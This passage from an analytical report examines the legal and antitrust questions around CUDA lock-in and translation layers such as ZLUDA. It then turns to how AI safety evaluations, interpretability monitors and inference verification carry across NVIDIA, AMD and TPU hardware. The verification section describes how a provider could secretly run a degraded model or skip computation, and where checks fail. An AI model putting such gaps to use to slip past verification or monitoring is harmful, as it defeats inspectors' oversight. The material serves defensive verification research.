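An imitator of CUDA would therefore find it harder to defend the purpose of its use and the effect on the market. The Supreme Court tightened the test for purpose in 2023, when it held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that a commercial use with substantially the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair unless the user has some other justification.

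An older case, *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), helps the imitators. In it, another appeals court considered a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. Connectix had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software to find out how it worked, but its finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court ruled that the copying was fair use, even though Sony could lose console sales to the product. Sony's copyright in the software did not give it control over every device that could play the games. NVIDIA would face the same difficulty, because it gives CUDA away and would mainly lose chip sales.

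### SAS Institute v. World Programming

European law is more favourable to companies that copy what a program does. SAS Institute sells statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming, a British company, wrote a competing system that could run customers' existing SAS programs. It had bought licences for a teaching edition of SAS and studied how the software behaved, without seeing the source code.

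In SAS Institute v World Programming (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. The court left open whether a language could be protected as a separate creative work. World Programming could still infringe copyright by reproducing SAS's manuals, so a company that imitates CUDA should write its own documentation.

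The EU's Software Directive also limits what a licence can forbid. Anyone entitled to use a program may observe and test it while running it normally, to find out the ideas behind it. They may decompile it only if they need the information to make an independently written program work with others, can't easily get it elsewhere, and decompile only the necessary parts. Contract terms that take away these rights are void.

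World Programming did much worse in the United States, where SAS sued for breach of contract. The licence for the teaching edition banned reverse engineering and allowed only non-production use. A jury found that World Programming had broken these terms and obtained the licence by fraud, and the court tripled the damages to about $79 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2017, but an English court refused to enforce the award in 2018. Another US appeals court rejected SAS's US copyright claims in 2023.

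The case suggests that NVIDIA's licence could be a greater legal risk than its copyright for a company in the United States. *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) also suggests this, because the Federal Circuit enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering even though copyright law alone might have allowed it.

### Hipify, SCALE and ZLUDA

The three tools copy different parts of CUDA and so carry different legal risks:

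| | Hipify and HIP | SCALE | ZLUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | CUDA source code | CUDA source code | A compiled program containing PTX |
| CUDA's function names | Changed | Kept | Kept |
| Clause on compiled output | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably applies to people who accepted the licence |
| US copyright | Depends on fair use if a court protects the structure of the interface | Depends on fair use, with more direct copying | As for SCALE, plus questions about the translated program |
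| EU copyright | Low risk after the SAS ruling | Low risk after the SAS ruling | Low risk for the interface, unclear for the translation |

In HIP, AMD renamed CUDA's functions, so it copied less of the exact wording than Google did from Java. This may not protect AMD from a copyright claim in the United States, because the Federal Circuit held that copyright also covered the organisation of Java's API, and AMD kept most of CUDA's organisation. But AMD has published HIP for years, and NVIDIA does not appear to have sued over it. If NVIDIA sued now, a court might take the delay into account, though the delay would not automatically defeat the claim.

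SCALE keeps CUDA's original names, which makes it more like Google's version of Java. Its engineers say they built it without NVIDIA's tools, which helps protect the company from a claim under NVIDIA's licence. But SCALE's customers may well have developed their programs with NVIDIA's toolkit.

ZLUDA's developers record the calls that NVIDIA's driver receives. EU law probably allows a licensed user to do this, because it amounts to observing the driver in normal use. The law may also allow decompiling where observation is not enough.

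People who use ZLUDA to run an application on an AMD card translate all of its kernels, which goes beyond finding out how an interface works. The application's developer usually owns the copyright in those kernels. European law lets lawful buyers make the translations they need to use a program for its intended purpose, unless their contract specifically says otherwise. A court would have to decide whether the intended purpose of a CUDA program includes running on an AMD card.

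ZLUDA's current instructions for llama.cpp create a particularly clear licensing problem because they tell users to compile the program with NVIDIA's toolkit. Those users accept NVIDIA's licence and then translate the toolkit's output for another maker's chip. Someone who owns a finished game and has never installed the toolkit is in a better legal position.

None of these copyright rulings settles patent questions. A company could write its own implementation of CUDA's interface without infringing copyright and still infringe a patent on how the software or chip works.

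### Why the clause is untested

No court appears to have ruled on NVIDIA's clause about compiled output, and as of 2024 ZLUDA's developer had heard nothing from NVIDIA.

The CUDA licence gives users a strong reason not to challenge it, because NVIDIA can end the licence of anyone who starts or joins a legal proceeding against the company over the toolkit. The user must then stop using the toolkit and destroy all copies, although products already distributed are unaffected. A company large enough to afford the lawsuit probably depends on CUDA for much of its work. Disputes must go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, under US and Delaware law.

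NVIDIA also has little reason to sue. If it lost, ZLUDA and similar projects would become safer investments. Even without a lawsuit, the legal uncertainty may deter cautious companies from building products on a translation layer.

A European case would also raise the question of whether the directive overrides the clause when the compiled program belongs to the user rather than NVIDIA. Under the licence, a court that finds a term unenforceable should narrow it only as far as necessary and leave the rest in force. NVIDIA could therefore lose the right to stop one kind of decompiling in Europe but keep the clause everywhere else.

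### NVIDIA's share and profits

NVIDIA's market share depends heavily on what counts as the market. Mizuho Securities estimated in 2024 that NVIDIA had between 70% and 95% of the AI chip market. That estimate is old, and Google and Amazon have since installed many more of their own chips. Suppose customers buy 100 chips, 80 of them from NVIDIA, while cloud companies make another 60 for themselves. NVIDIA then has 80% of the chips sold but 50% of all new chips. A competition authority has to decide whether the other 60 are real alternatives for a customer who wants to buy chips.

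NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, 110% more than a year earlier. The company's gross margin was 74.8%, so a product that sold for $10,000 cost about $2,520 to make, on average. After research, sales and administrative expenses, its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

Switching costs can help sustain such margins because they let NVIDIA charge more than a rival would for the same work. If the work would cost R on a rival's chips and moving the software would cost C, the buyer saves money by staying with NVIDIA at any price below R + C. Lock-in therefore allows a premium of up to C/R over the rival's price. With the $3 million software bill from the first section, the premium could reach 30% for a buyer who would spend $10 million on the rival's chips, but 0.3% for one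 who would spend $1 billion.

If only their own porting costs mattered, NVIDIA's largest customers should therefore pay almost no premium for lock-in. Yet $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue came from hyperscale customers, mainly the biggest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of NVIDIA's filing.

Part of the explanation is that cloud companies rent many of these chips to other firms. Amazon can port its own programs to Trainium, but not its customers' programs. If 1,000 customers each had to spend $3 million to switch, moving them all would cost $3 billion, spread across customers the cloud company doesn't control. It has to keep buying NVIDIA's chips for those who don't want to move.

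Lock-in is only one possible reason for the high margins. NVIDIA also sells very fast chips, networks that connect them well, and complete systems that it delivers in large numbers when demand is high. A competition authority that attributed the whole margin to CUDA would have to explain why buyers would pay much less for the same hardware if its software were portable.

### The case for NVIDIA

NVIDIA can argue that customers choose CUDA because its parts work well together. When NVIDIA added cuDNN, researchers got faster training with few changes to their programs. NVIDIA had also funded CUDA for years before deep learning made it valuable. A company does not break competition law just by making a product that customers find hard to leave.

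Large buyers have alternatives. Meta serves models on Google's TPUs, and Anthropic plans to install two gigawatts of AMD's chips. These examples weaken any claim that CUDA leaves customers with no choice, although both companies have far more engineers and bargaining power than an ordinary customer.

NVIDIA's rivals also caused many of their own difficulties. AMD gave its programmers too few machines for testing, and Amazon replaced its PyTorch software twice. Intel and AMD stopped funding ZLUDA. The OpenCL committee's members designed its slow procedures themselves, and those procedures had little to do with NVIDIA's licence. If a rival could have won customers by spending more on software, a regulator should hesitate to make NVIDIA do the work instead.

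In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a US appeals court accepted that Windows had a strong advantage because most programs ran only on Windows, which it called the "applications barrier to entry". Microsoft could lawfully have that advantage, but it broke the law by protecting it with restrictive contracts and other conduct that shut out competitors. CUDA gives NVIDIA a similar advantage, so a US case against NVIDIA would need evidence of comparable conduct. EU law likewise allows a company to hold a dominant position but prohibits abusing it.

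### The French opinion and inquiry

France has paid the most direct attention to CUDA. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and expressed concern about NVIDIA's investments in cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave. Such an opinion describes market risks and does not find that a company has broken the law.

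The authority has a separate inquiry into NVIDIA. Investigators raided the company's French offices in September 2023, during a wider examination of cloud computing. Umberto Berkani, who leads the authority's investigations, said the inquiry was "nearing the end" but gave no date for a decision, according to a Reuters report from 9 July cited in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The inquiry was still open in late October.

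That inquiry may well cover CUDA, given the warning in the opinion, but the public reports do not confirm this. They also do not say whether the investigators object to the licence, to how NVIDIA combines software and hardware, or to something else.

### Cases in the United States, the EU and China

The US Department of Justice has been investigating NVIDIA since Joe Biden's presidency. The investigation covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. It was still under way in November, with no sign of criminal charges, according to Semafor reporting relayed by DoNews. Public accounts do not name CUDA as a subject of the investigation.

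The department is also asking about NVIDIA's plan to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. According to Stan, officials want to know whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face to harm rivals. This may become the US case with the greatest effect on software lock-in. Hugging Face has helped adapt popular open models to Amazon's chips. As its owner, NVIDIA could make sure every new model worked on CUDA first and leave versions for other chips until later. NVIDIA has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Qualcomm's purchase of Modular raises a similar concern, but Qualcomm has a much smaller share of the AI chip market.

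Another US review concerns Groq, a start-up that made inference chips. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives without buying the company. Kitson (2026) reports in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* that officials are examining whether NVIDIA designed the deal to avoid antitrust rules. Kitson values the deal at $17 billion and Stan at $20 billion. The deal matters for competition between chips but has no known connection with CUDA's licence.

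NVIDIA could also face an antitrust lawsuit over its financing of smaller cloud companies, which helps them buy its chips, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). This financing could indirectly strengthen lock-in, since a cloud company that fills its data centres with NVIDIA's chips gives its customers another reason to keep using CUDA.

The European Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case about CUDA. In December 2024 it unconditionally approved NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among jobs. The Commission thought NVIDIA probably had a dominant position in data-centre GPUs, but concluded that customers would still have other software options. The approval covered only that purchase, not NVIDIA's conduct in general.

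China's case, which began in December 2024, stems from NVIDIA's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a network equipment maker. The Chinese regulator had approved the purchase on conditions that included fair supply to Chinese customers. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had violated competition law. According to Game Industry Library's summary of NVIDIA's February 2026 annual report, the finding concerns NVIDIA's compliance with US export controls, under which it sold weaker products in China. NVIDIA could face fines and restrictions on its business. The dispute is mainly about hardware and supply, and CUDA is not part of the known findings.

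| Authority | Subject | Latest known status | Is CUDA part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | NVIDIA's conduct | Inquiry nearly finished in July 2026 | Possibly, after the 2024 opinion |
| US Department of Justice | NVIDIA's conduct | Under way in November 2026 | Not publicly |
| US Department of Justice | Hugging Face purchase | Questions in October 2026 | Not directly, but it could affect software for rival chips |
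| US Department of Justice | Groq licence | Under review in September 2026 | No known link |
| European Commission | Run:ai purchase | Approved in December 2024 | No |
| China | Mellanox conditions and competition law | Preliminary finding, still described that way in February 2026 | Not publicly |

### Striking the clause

The simplest remedy would be for NVIDIA to delete the clause on compiled output, either voluntarily or under an order. ZLUDA's users would no longer risk breaching it, and a company considering a commercial translation layer would have one less legal problem to explain to investors. NVIDIA would also have to change the clause that restricts the toolkit to NVIDIA systems. Otherwise it could still object when someone compiled a program with nvcc to run it through ZLUDA.

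This remedy would require no engineering work from NVIDIA, but it would not add any of the functions ZLUDA lacks, and a lawful translation layer would still need someone to fund and maintain it. The effect on the market would probably be small at first.

### Publishing the specifications

An authority could go further and order NVIDIA to document how CUDA behaves. PTX already has a manual, but the developers of ZLUDA and SCALE had to work out a lot of undocumented behaviour. Complete documentation could save both teams months of work and would also give AI agents better information.

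The European Commission tried this remedy in 2004, when it ordered Microsoft to provide the information that rival server software needed to work with Windows. Microsoft's first documentation was incomplete, and in 2006 the Commission fined it another €280.5 million for failing to comply. The developers of Samba, an open-source program that shares files with Windows computers, paid a single fee of €10,000 for access to the documentation at the end of 2007, more than three years after the order.

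A three-year delay would make documentation nearly useless for AI chips, since NVIDIA would have released new generations by then. An order would have to require publication by the time NVIDIA's customers received each feature, and someone technically competent would have to check that the documents were complete. Even then, the documents would only describe what each function must do, and AMD would still have to work out how to do it fast on its own hardware.

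### Mandated interoperability and the incentive to invest

The strongest remedy would oblige NVIDIA to help CUDA programs run on other chips. The company might have to license its libraries for use with rival hardware, provide tests that competitors could run, or accept other chipmakers' code in its software. NVIDIA has already accepted AMD's code in NIXL, so accepting such code is practical for at least some open-source projects. Licensing cuBLAS would help much less on its own, because its kernels are compiled for NVIDIA chips and someone would have to write new ones for other hardware.

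US courts rarely force a company to help its competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that such orders can reduce the incentive to invest and require judges to set prices and terms. EU courts go further. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that refusing to make a platform work with another company's app can be an abuse if the owner developed the platform for outside companies to use. NVIDIA designed CUDA for outside programmers, but the app maker in the Google case wanted access to the platform, whereas AMD would want programs written for CUDA to run on competing hardware. No court has decided whether the Android Auto rule covers such a request.

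NVIDIA's best objection to mandated interoperability is that it would discourage investment. NVIDIA spent years building CUDA with no guarantee that the work would pay off, and it earns the money back through chip sales. If rivals could use each new library straight away, they would benefit from work that NVIDIA had paid for. Rivals might also invest less in their own software and become even more dependent on an interface that NVIDIA controls.

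NVIDIA could charge much less and still afford its current investment. In the October quarter, it spent $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration. If it had sold the same products at half the price, it would have had about $58 billion of revenue, $29 billion of production costs and still about $20 billion of operating income. But NVIDIA would have less reason to spend a billion dollars on a library if it helped sell as many AMD chips as NVIDIA chips.

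The objection is much weaker against deleting the clause or publishing accurate documentation. AMD would still have to design competitive chips and write and test fast kernels, while NVIDIA would keep its own code and the advantage of releasing each feature first. An authority that found unlawful conduct could start with those two measures, and would need stronger evidence before ordering NVIDIA to share its libraries.

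## Safety tools and checks across different chips

A company that moves a model to another maker's chips also has to move the tools it uses to check that the model is safe. Interpretability tools read a model's internal activity while it works. Safety evaluations test its behaviour, for example whether it refuses to help with a cyberattack. Inference verification lets a customer or an inspector check that a provider ran the model it claims to run, and confidential computing lets a chip prove which software it is running. All of these depend to some extent on the software underneath the model, and researchers have done most of the work on NVIDIA's chips:

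| | NVIDIA | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability in ordinary PyTorch | Works | Probably works with few changes | Probably works in eager mode |
| Safety evaluations | Run | Run, but results can differ | Run, but results can differ |
| Inference verification | Demonstrated on several generations | Arithmetic modelled, no known full demonstration | No known demonstration |
| Confidential computing | Available with a suitable CPU | Listed as a feature of the MI455X | Outside the GPU systems |

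The entries with "probably" are inferences from how PyTorch works, because tests of particular interpretability tools on these chips are scarce.

### Why the same model answers differently

Kernels for different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding then makes their results differ slightly. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

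Matrix units cause further differences that no software setting can remove. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) tests AMD's units with numbers chosen to expose each rounding step and compares the results with NVIDIA's. With 16-bit inputs, an H100 adds 16 products at a time and cuts off the digits it can't store. An MI300X adds eight at a time and rounds the final result to the nearest number. With 8-bit inputs, the H100 keeps 13 binary places while adding, and the MI300X keeps 24. By these figures, 1 × 1 + 1/128 × 1/128 would give exactly 1 on an H100 and about 1.00006 on an MI300X. The makers don't document this behaviour.

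Such small errors can change whole answers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in tests meant to be reproducible, the program picks the token with the highest score. Suppose "yes" scores 12.30 and "no" scores 12.29. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can store 12.25 and 12.3125 but nothing in between, so both scores become 12.3125, and a tiny change in an earlier layer can determine which token is picked. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

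Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a model's output differs between three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. At about 1% of positions, the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.1, which makes the better token at most 11% more likely than the other. Changing the GPU typically moved this gap by about 0.06. A 1,000-token answer contains about ten such near-ties, so its text will often differ between GPUs. Across three small models and four tests, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems.

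Test scores change along with the text, although a different text can still contain the right answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, varied by up to 9%, or about three questions.

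### Making the answers match

Even on a single GPU, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Serving software processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects which kernel runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The company then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and 1,000 runs of a smaller model matched bit for bit. Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown in matrix multiplication at about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a throughput loss of about 61.5% for the first version of the whole system.

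Those kernels give matching results only on one type of chip. Cooper and colleagues wrote a set called ReproFuse that also matches across NVIDIA generations. It avoids the matrix units and uses the GPU's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding follows a public standard. The tile sizes and the order of additions depend only on the shape of the matrices. An earlier method, LayerCast, also calculates in 32 bits but lets NVIDIA's library choose the order. The table shows how many problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, got different texts on different GPUs:

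| Model | Standard 16-bit | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 88.86% | 0.15% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.64% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.81% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

The 0.08% is one problem, in which an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't replace changed how an almost exact tie was resolved. The final answer was still the same.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But it doesn't use the chip units that normally do most of a model's arithmetic, so it probably suits audits better than a busy service. Any chip that follows the rounding standard could in principle produce the same bits, but Cooper and colleagues call matching results across chips from different makers an open problem.

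### AMD's accuracy failures with DeepSeek-R1

Rounding differences of this kind are harmless to most users. Some differences between platforms come from faults, and these can be much larger. Shan and colleagues found several when they ran GSM8K on DeepSeek-R1 as part of their InferenceX benchmark. All of them occurred in disaggregated inference on AMD's chips, where separate machines process the prompt and produce the answer:

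| Setup | GSM8K score | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Without DP-attention | Above 95% | Worked |
| With DP-attention, before March 2026 | Near 0 | Fixed |
| Experts spread across GPUs, few simultaneous requests | 0 | Patched in June |
| Experts spread across GPUs, 64 simultaneous requests | About 80% | Still open |
| Experts spread across GPUs, other loads | About 94% | Worked |

DP-attention gives each GPU the attention calculations for different requests, so the GPUs don't all need copies of the same data. Disaggregation worked without DP-attention, and the near-zero scores appeared only when both ran together.

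The score of 0 came from a kernel that combined the experts' results in memory without clearing it first, so numbers left there by an earlier calculation went into the total. The model still wrote fluent text, so someone who checked only that the service responded in good English could easily have missed the fault.

The drop to 80% accuracy is harder to find because it depends on load. The model answered about 94% of questions correctly with 32 simultaneous requests but about 80% with 64, so a tester who sent only 32 at a time would have missed the problem. Shan and colleagues report that AMD attributed the drop to unusual numerical cases in its low-precision kernels, which only a batch size of 64 triggers, and declined to prioritize a fix.

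These results are evidence about AMD's software at one point in time and don't show that its chips calculate badly. GSM8K measures mathematics, not safety, but a fault that corrupts a model's arithmetic could plausibly affect its refusals too. A safety evaluation run at a load where the fault doesn't appear would also miss it.

### When an evaluation describes a different system

Most comparisons between chips find small differences. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3. The largest gap in accuracy between platforms averaged 0.82 percentage points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had a larger effect.

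DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. Its accuracy was two to three points lower on the MI300X than on the H200, and it made up answers more often. On the H200, the rate of made-up answers rose from 6.35% to 8.43% as the temperature increased. On the MI300X, it was exactly 14.38% at three temperatures, which suggests a fault in the setup, perhaps a temperature setting that had no effect. Whatever the cause, someone who tested the model only on the H200 would have underestimated how often the AMD service made up answers.

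Anthropic had a similar problem with TPUs in August and September 2025. It serves Claude on Trainium, NVIDIA and TPU hardware and aims for the same quality on all of them. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes two faults on TPU servers and a third, unrelated to the type of chip, that sent requests to the wrong servers. One of the TPU faults was a wrong setting that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

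The remaining fault was in the TPU compiler, XLA. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler did some steps in 32 bits because this was faster. Two steps could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error, in a fast routine for finding the most likely tokens. With some batch sizes and model setups, the routine occasionally returned entirely wrong tokens. The error could also appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

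Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Even a very sensitive evaluation could not have found a fault in the TPU compiler if it ran only on NVIDIA hardware.

Comparing platforms takes many tests if the behaviour is rare. By the usual statistical standard, about 90 questions per platform give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a rate from 94% to 80%. For the same chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 prompts per platform. They also have to keep everything else the same. Llama 3.2's instructions normally include the current date, and when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone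 caused up to 37.6% of answers to differ between GPUs.

Careful engineering can produce nearly the same training results on two platforms, though few companies that use AI models could do it. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trains tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, and that training loss, a measure of prediction error, differs by no more than 0.3% between the two. To get there, Meta had to deal with silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and with AMD monitoring tools that were at first less mature than NVIDIA's.

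### Reading a model's internal activity

An interpretability tool usually attaches a Python function, called a hook, to a layer of the model. PyTorch calls the hook with the layer's output each time the layer finishes. A researcher can save that output, search it for patterns that correspond to something like deception, or change it and see how the model's answer changes.

Hooks contain no chip-specific code, so a tool written entirely in PyTorch should run on AMD's version of PyTorch with little change, and on TorchTPU when TorchTPU runs operations eagerly. A tool with its own CUDA kernels needs to be ported.

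Reading a model's internal activity in a real service is difficult even on NVIDIA hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains that vLLM's public interface provides only token probabilities. Programmers can attach hooks inside vLLM, but these break easily between versions, don't work when vLLM records and replays kernel launches, and don't easily recover the whole KV cache when several GPUs share a model. Faster kernels can also remove the numbers a researcher wants. FlashAttention, for instance, never writes out the full table of attention scores. Monitoring a production model across different chips probably requires support in the serving software itself.

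A monitor may also need new settings after a move to another chip. Cankaya found that changing from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 on the same type of GPU altered one model's internal values by 1 to 5%. A detector that raises an alarm when some value passes 0.9 might therefore raise more or fewer alarms on another chip. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but a developer can check it by running the same prompts on both chips.

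### Checking which model a provider ran

A provider that advertises a 16-bit model can save money by secretly running a 4-bit version. Karvonen and colleagues developed a check for this, Token-DiFR, which a customer or inspector can run if they have the model's weights. The provider generates the answer using a random seed that this verifier knows. The verifier then processes the finished answer with their own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating it, and calculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.

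More than 98% of the tokens matched when the provider was honest. Where they differed, the verifier measured how far the provider's token was behind the verifier's own choice and averaged this over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit models from honestly served ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Differences between chips make small deviations harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed honest providers to use either A100s or H200s, the check still caught 4-bit versions of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. It could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a fault that chose randomly between the two best tokens 1% of the time, though it could detect both when the provider and the verifier had the same hardware and software. Since NVIDIA and AMD round differently in their matrix units, a check that accepts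 both companies' chips would probably have to tolerate at least as much variation.

Cankaya's approach removes the tolerance. On NVIDIA chips, a verifier could reproduce vLLM's output bit for bit if it knew the GPU model, exact weights, software versions, batch sizes and how the model was split across GPUs, except when a few kernels let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on ordinary CPUs. In tests on parts of the model Qwen3-4B, its results matched those of an A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit.

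Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an agreement between rival countries to limit AI development. An inspector would recalculate a random sample of the recorded work. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 0.1% false records, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance. Counting only the arithmetic, three server CPUs could check 3,200 requests a day, but the overhead of imitating a GPU would raise the number of CPUs needed to at least 30.

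Closed software makes this kind of verification harder. Cankaya had to catalogue which kernels cuBLAS picks for each matrix size and could not reproduce some secret kernels that the H100 uses for short prompts. AMD publishes the source code of most of its kernels, which might make this part of an AMD version easier to write. Researchers have already modelled the rounding in AMD's matrix units, but Cankaya's full verification covers only NVIDIA chips.

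An inspector can also use small rounding errors to identify the hardware and software that produced an answer. If every chip gave the same bits, evaluations would transfer easily between chips, but the inspector could no longer tell from the output which chip had run the model. Similarly, if a kernel's results don't depend on batch size, the inspector can't use them to tell how many requests the provider was handling. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results let inspectors determine such facts.

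Neither method suits customers of a closed model because they don't have its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and later proves that randomly chosen parts of a calculation match the fingerprint, without revealing the weights. It rejected no honest results among 1.85 million blocks of matrix work on NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware. A proof for a tiny model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 450 seconds of GPU time, and the mathematical argument that this version keeps the weights secret is unfinished. With the default settings, a provider could also skip almost half the work in every answer without being caught. Lowering that share to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system needs measured error limits for each kernel, so someone would have to measure them again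 for AMD's chips or TPUs.

### Chips that prove what they run

Confidential computing protects data and programs even from the machine's owner. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip measures its firmware and settings and signs a report with a key that customers can trace back to the maker. A customer checks this report, a step called attestation, before sending private data or model weights.

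For confidential computing, NVIDIA's GPUs need a CPU that can run a protected virtual machine using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). A customer may therefore trust both AMD for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. The example in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a Dell server, two AMD processors, their firmware version and eight NVIDIA GPUs. Changing any of these could mean validating the setup again.

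AMD's white paper on the MI455X lists a protected mode of its own, a built-in root of trust and optional encryption of the links between GPUs. These are the main features a customer would need, though AMD's list is weaker evidence than an outside security test. Song writes that GPU attestation does not extend to TPUs or Trainium. Google and Amazon could still offer separate systems for their own chips, but customers would need different software and keys to check the attestation reports.

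Attestation can confirm that a server started with approved software, but not that the software works. An AMD server with the uncleared-memory fault would have passed attestation, because it was running the program its owner had chosen. Customers also have to trust the maker's keys and firmware.

### One platform or several

A dominant platform makes safety tools easier to build and use. Researchers who write a verification program for NVIDIA's GPUs can apply it to a large share of the world's AI services. Inspectors enforcing an international agreement would have to model fewer ways that chips round numbers. A government that wanted a safeguard built into the chips would have to persuade or compel only one company.

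If customers depended on NVIDIA alone, it could decide which protections its chips offer, what they cost and who may inspect the firmware. If attackers stole its signing keys or found a flaw in the protected mode, they might be able to forge the chips' signed reports wherever customers rely on them. With several chipmakers, one such failure would affect only part of the industry.

Having several platforms has already limited the damage from ordinary faults. The two TPU faults at Anthropic did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. A second platform also lets engineers compare results. Anthropic showed Google's compiler engineers one of the faults with a short program that gave correct results on a CPU and wrong ones on a TPU. Compilers from different makers are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a difference between two chips' results is a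 useful warning.

Running a model on several kinds of chip requires more testing. With three kinds of chip and four setups each, a safety test of 2,300 prompts grows to 27,600, even without varying the load. A large developer can manage that, and the protection against a single point of failure is probably worth the extra work. A small provider that relies on a published evaluation from NVIDIA hardware and then rents whichever chips are cheapest doesn't know whether the results still apply.
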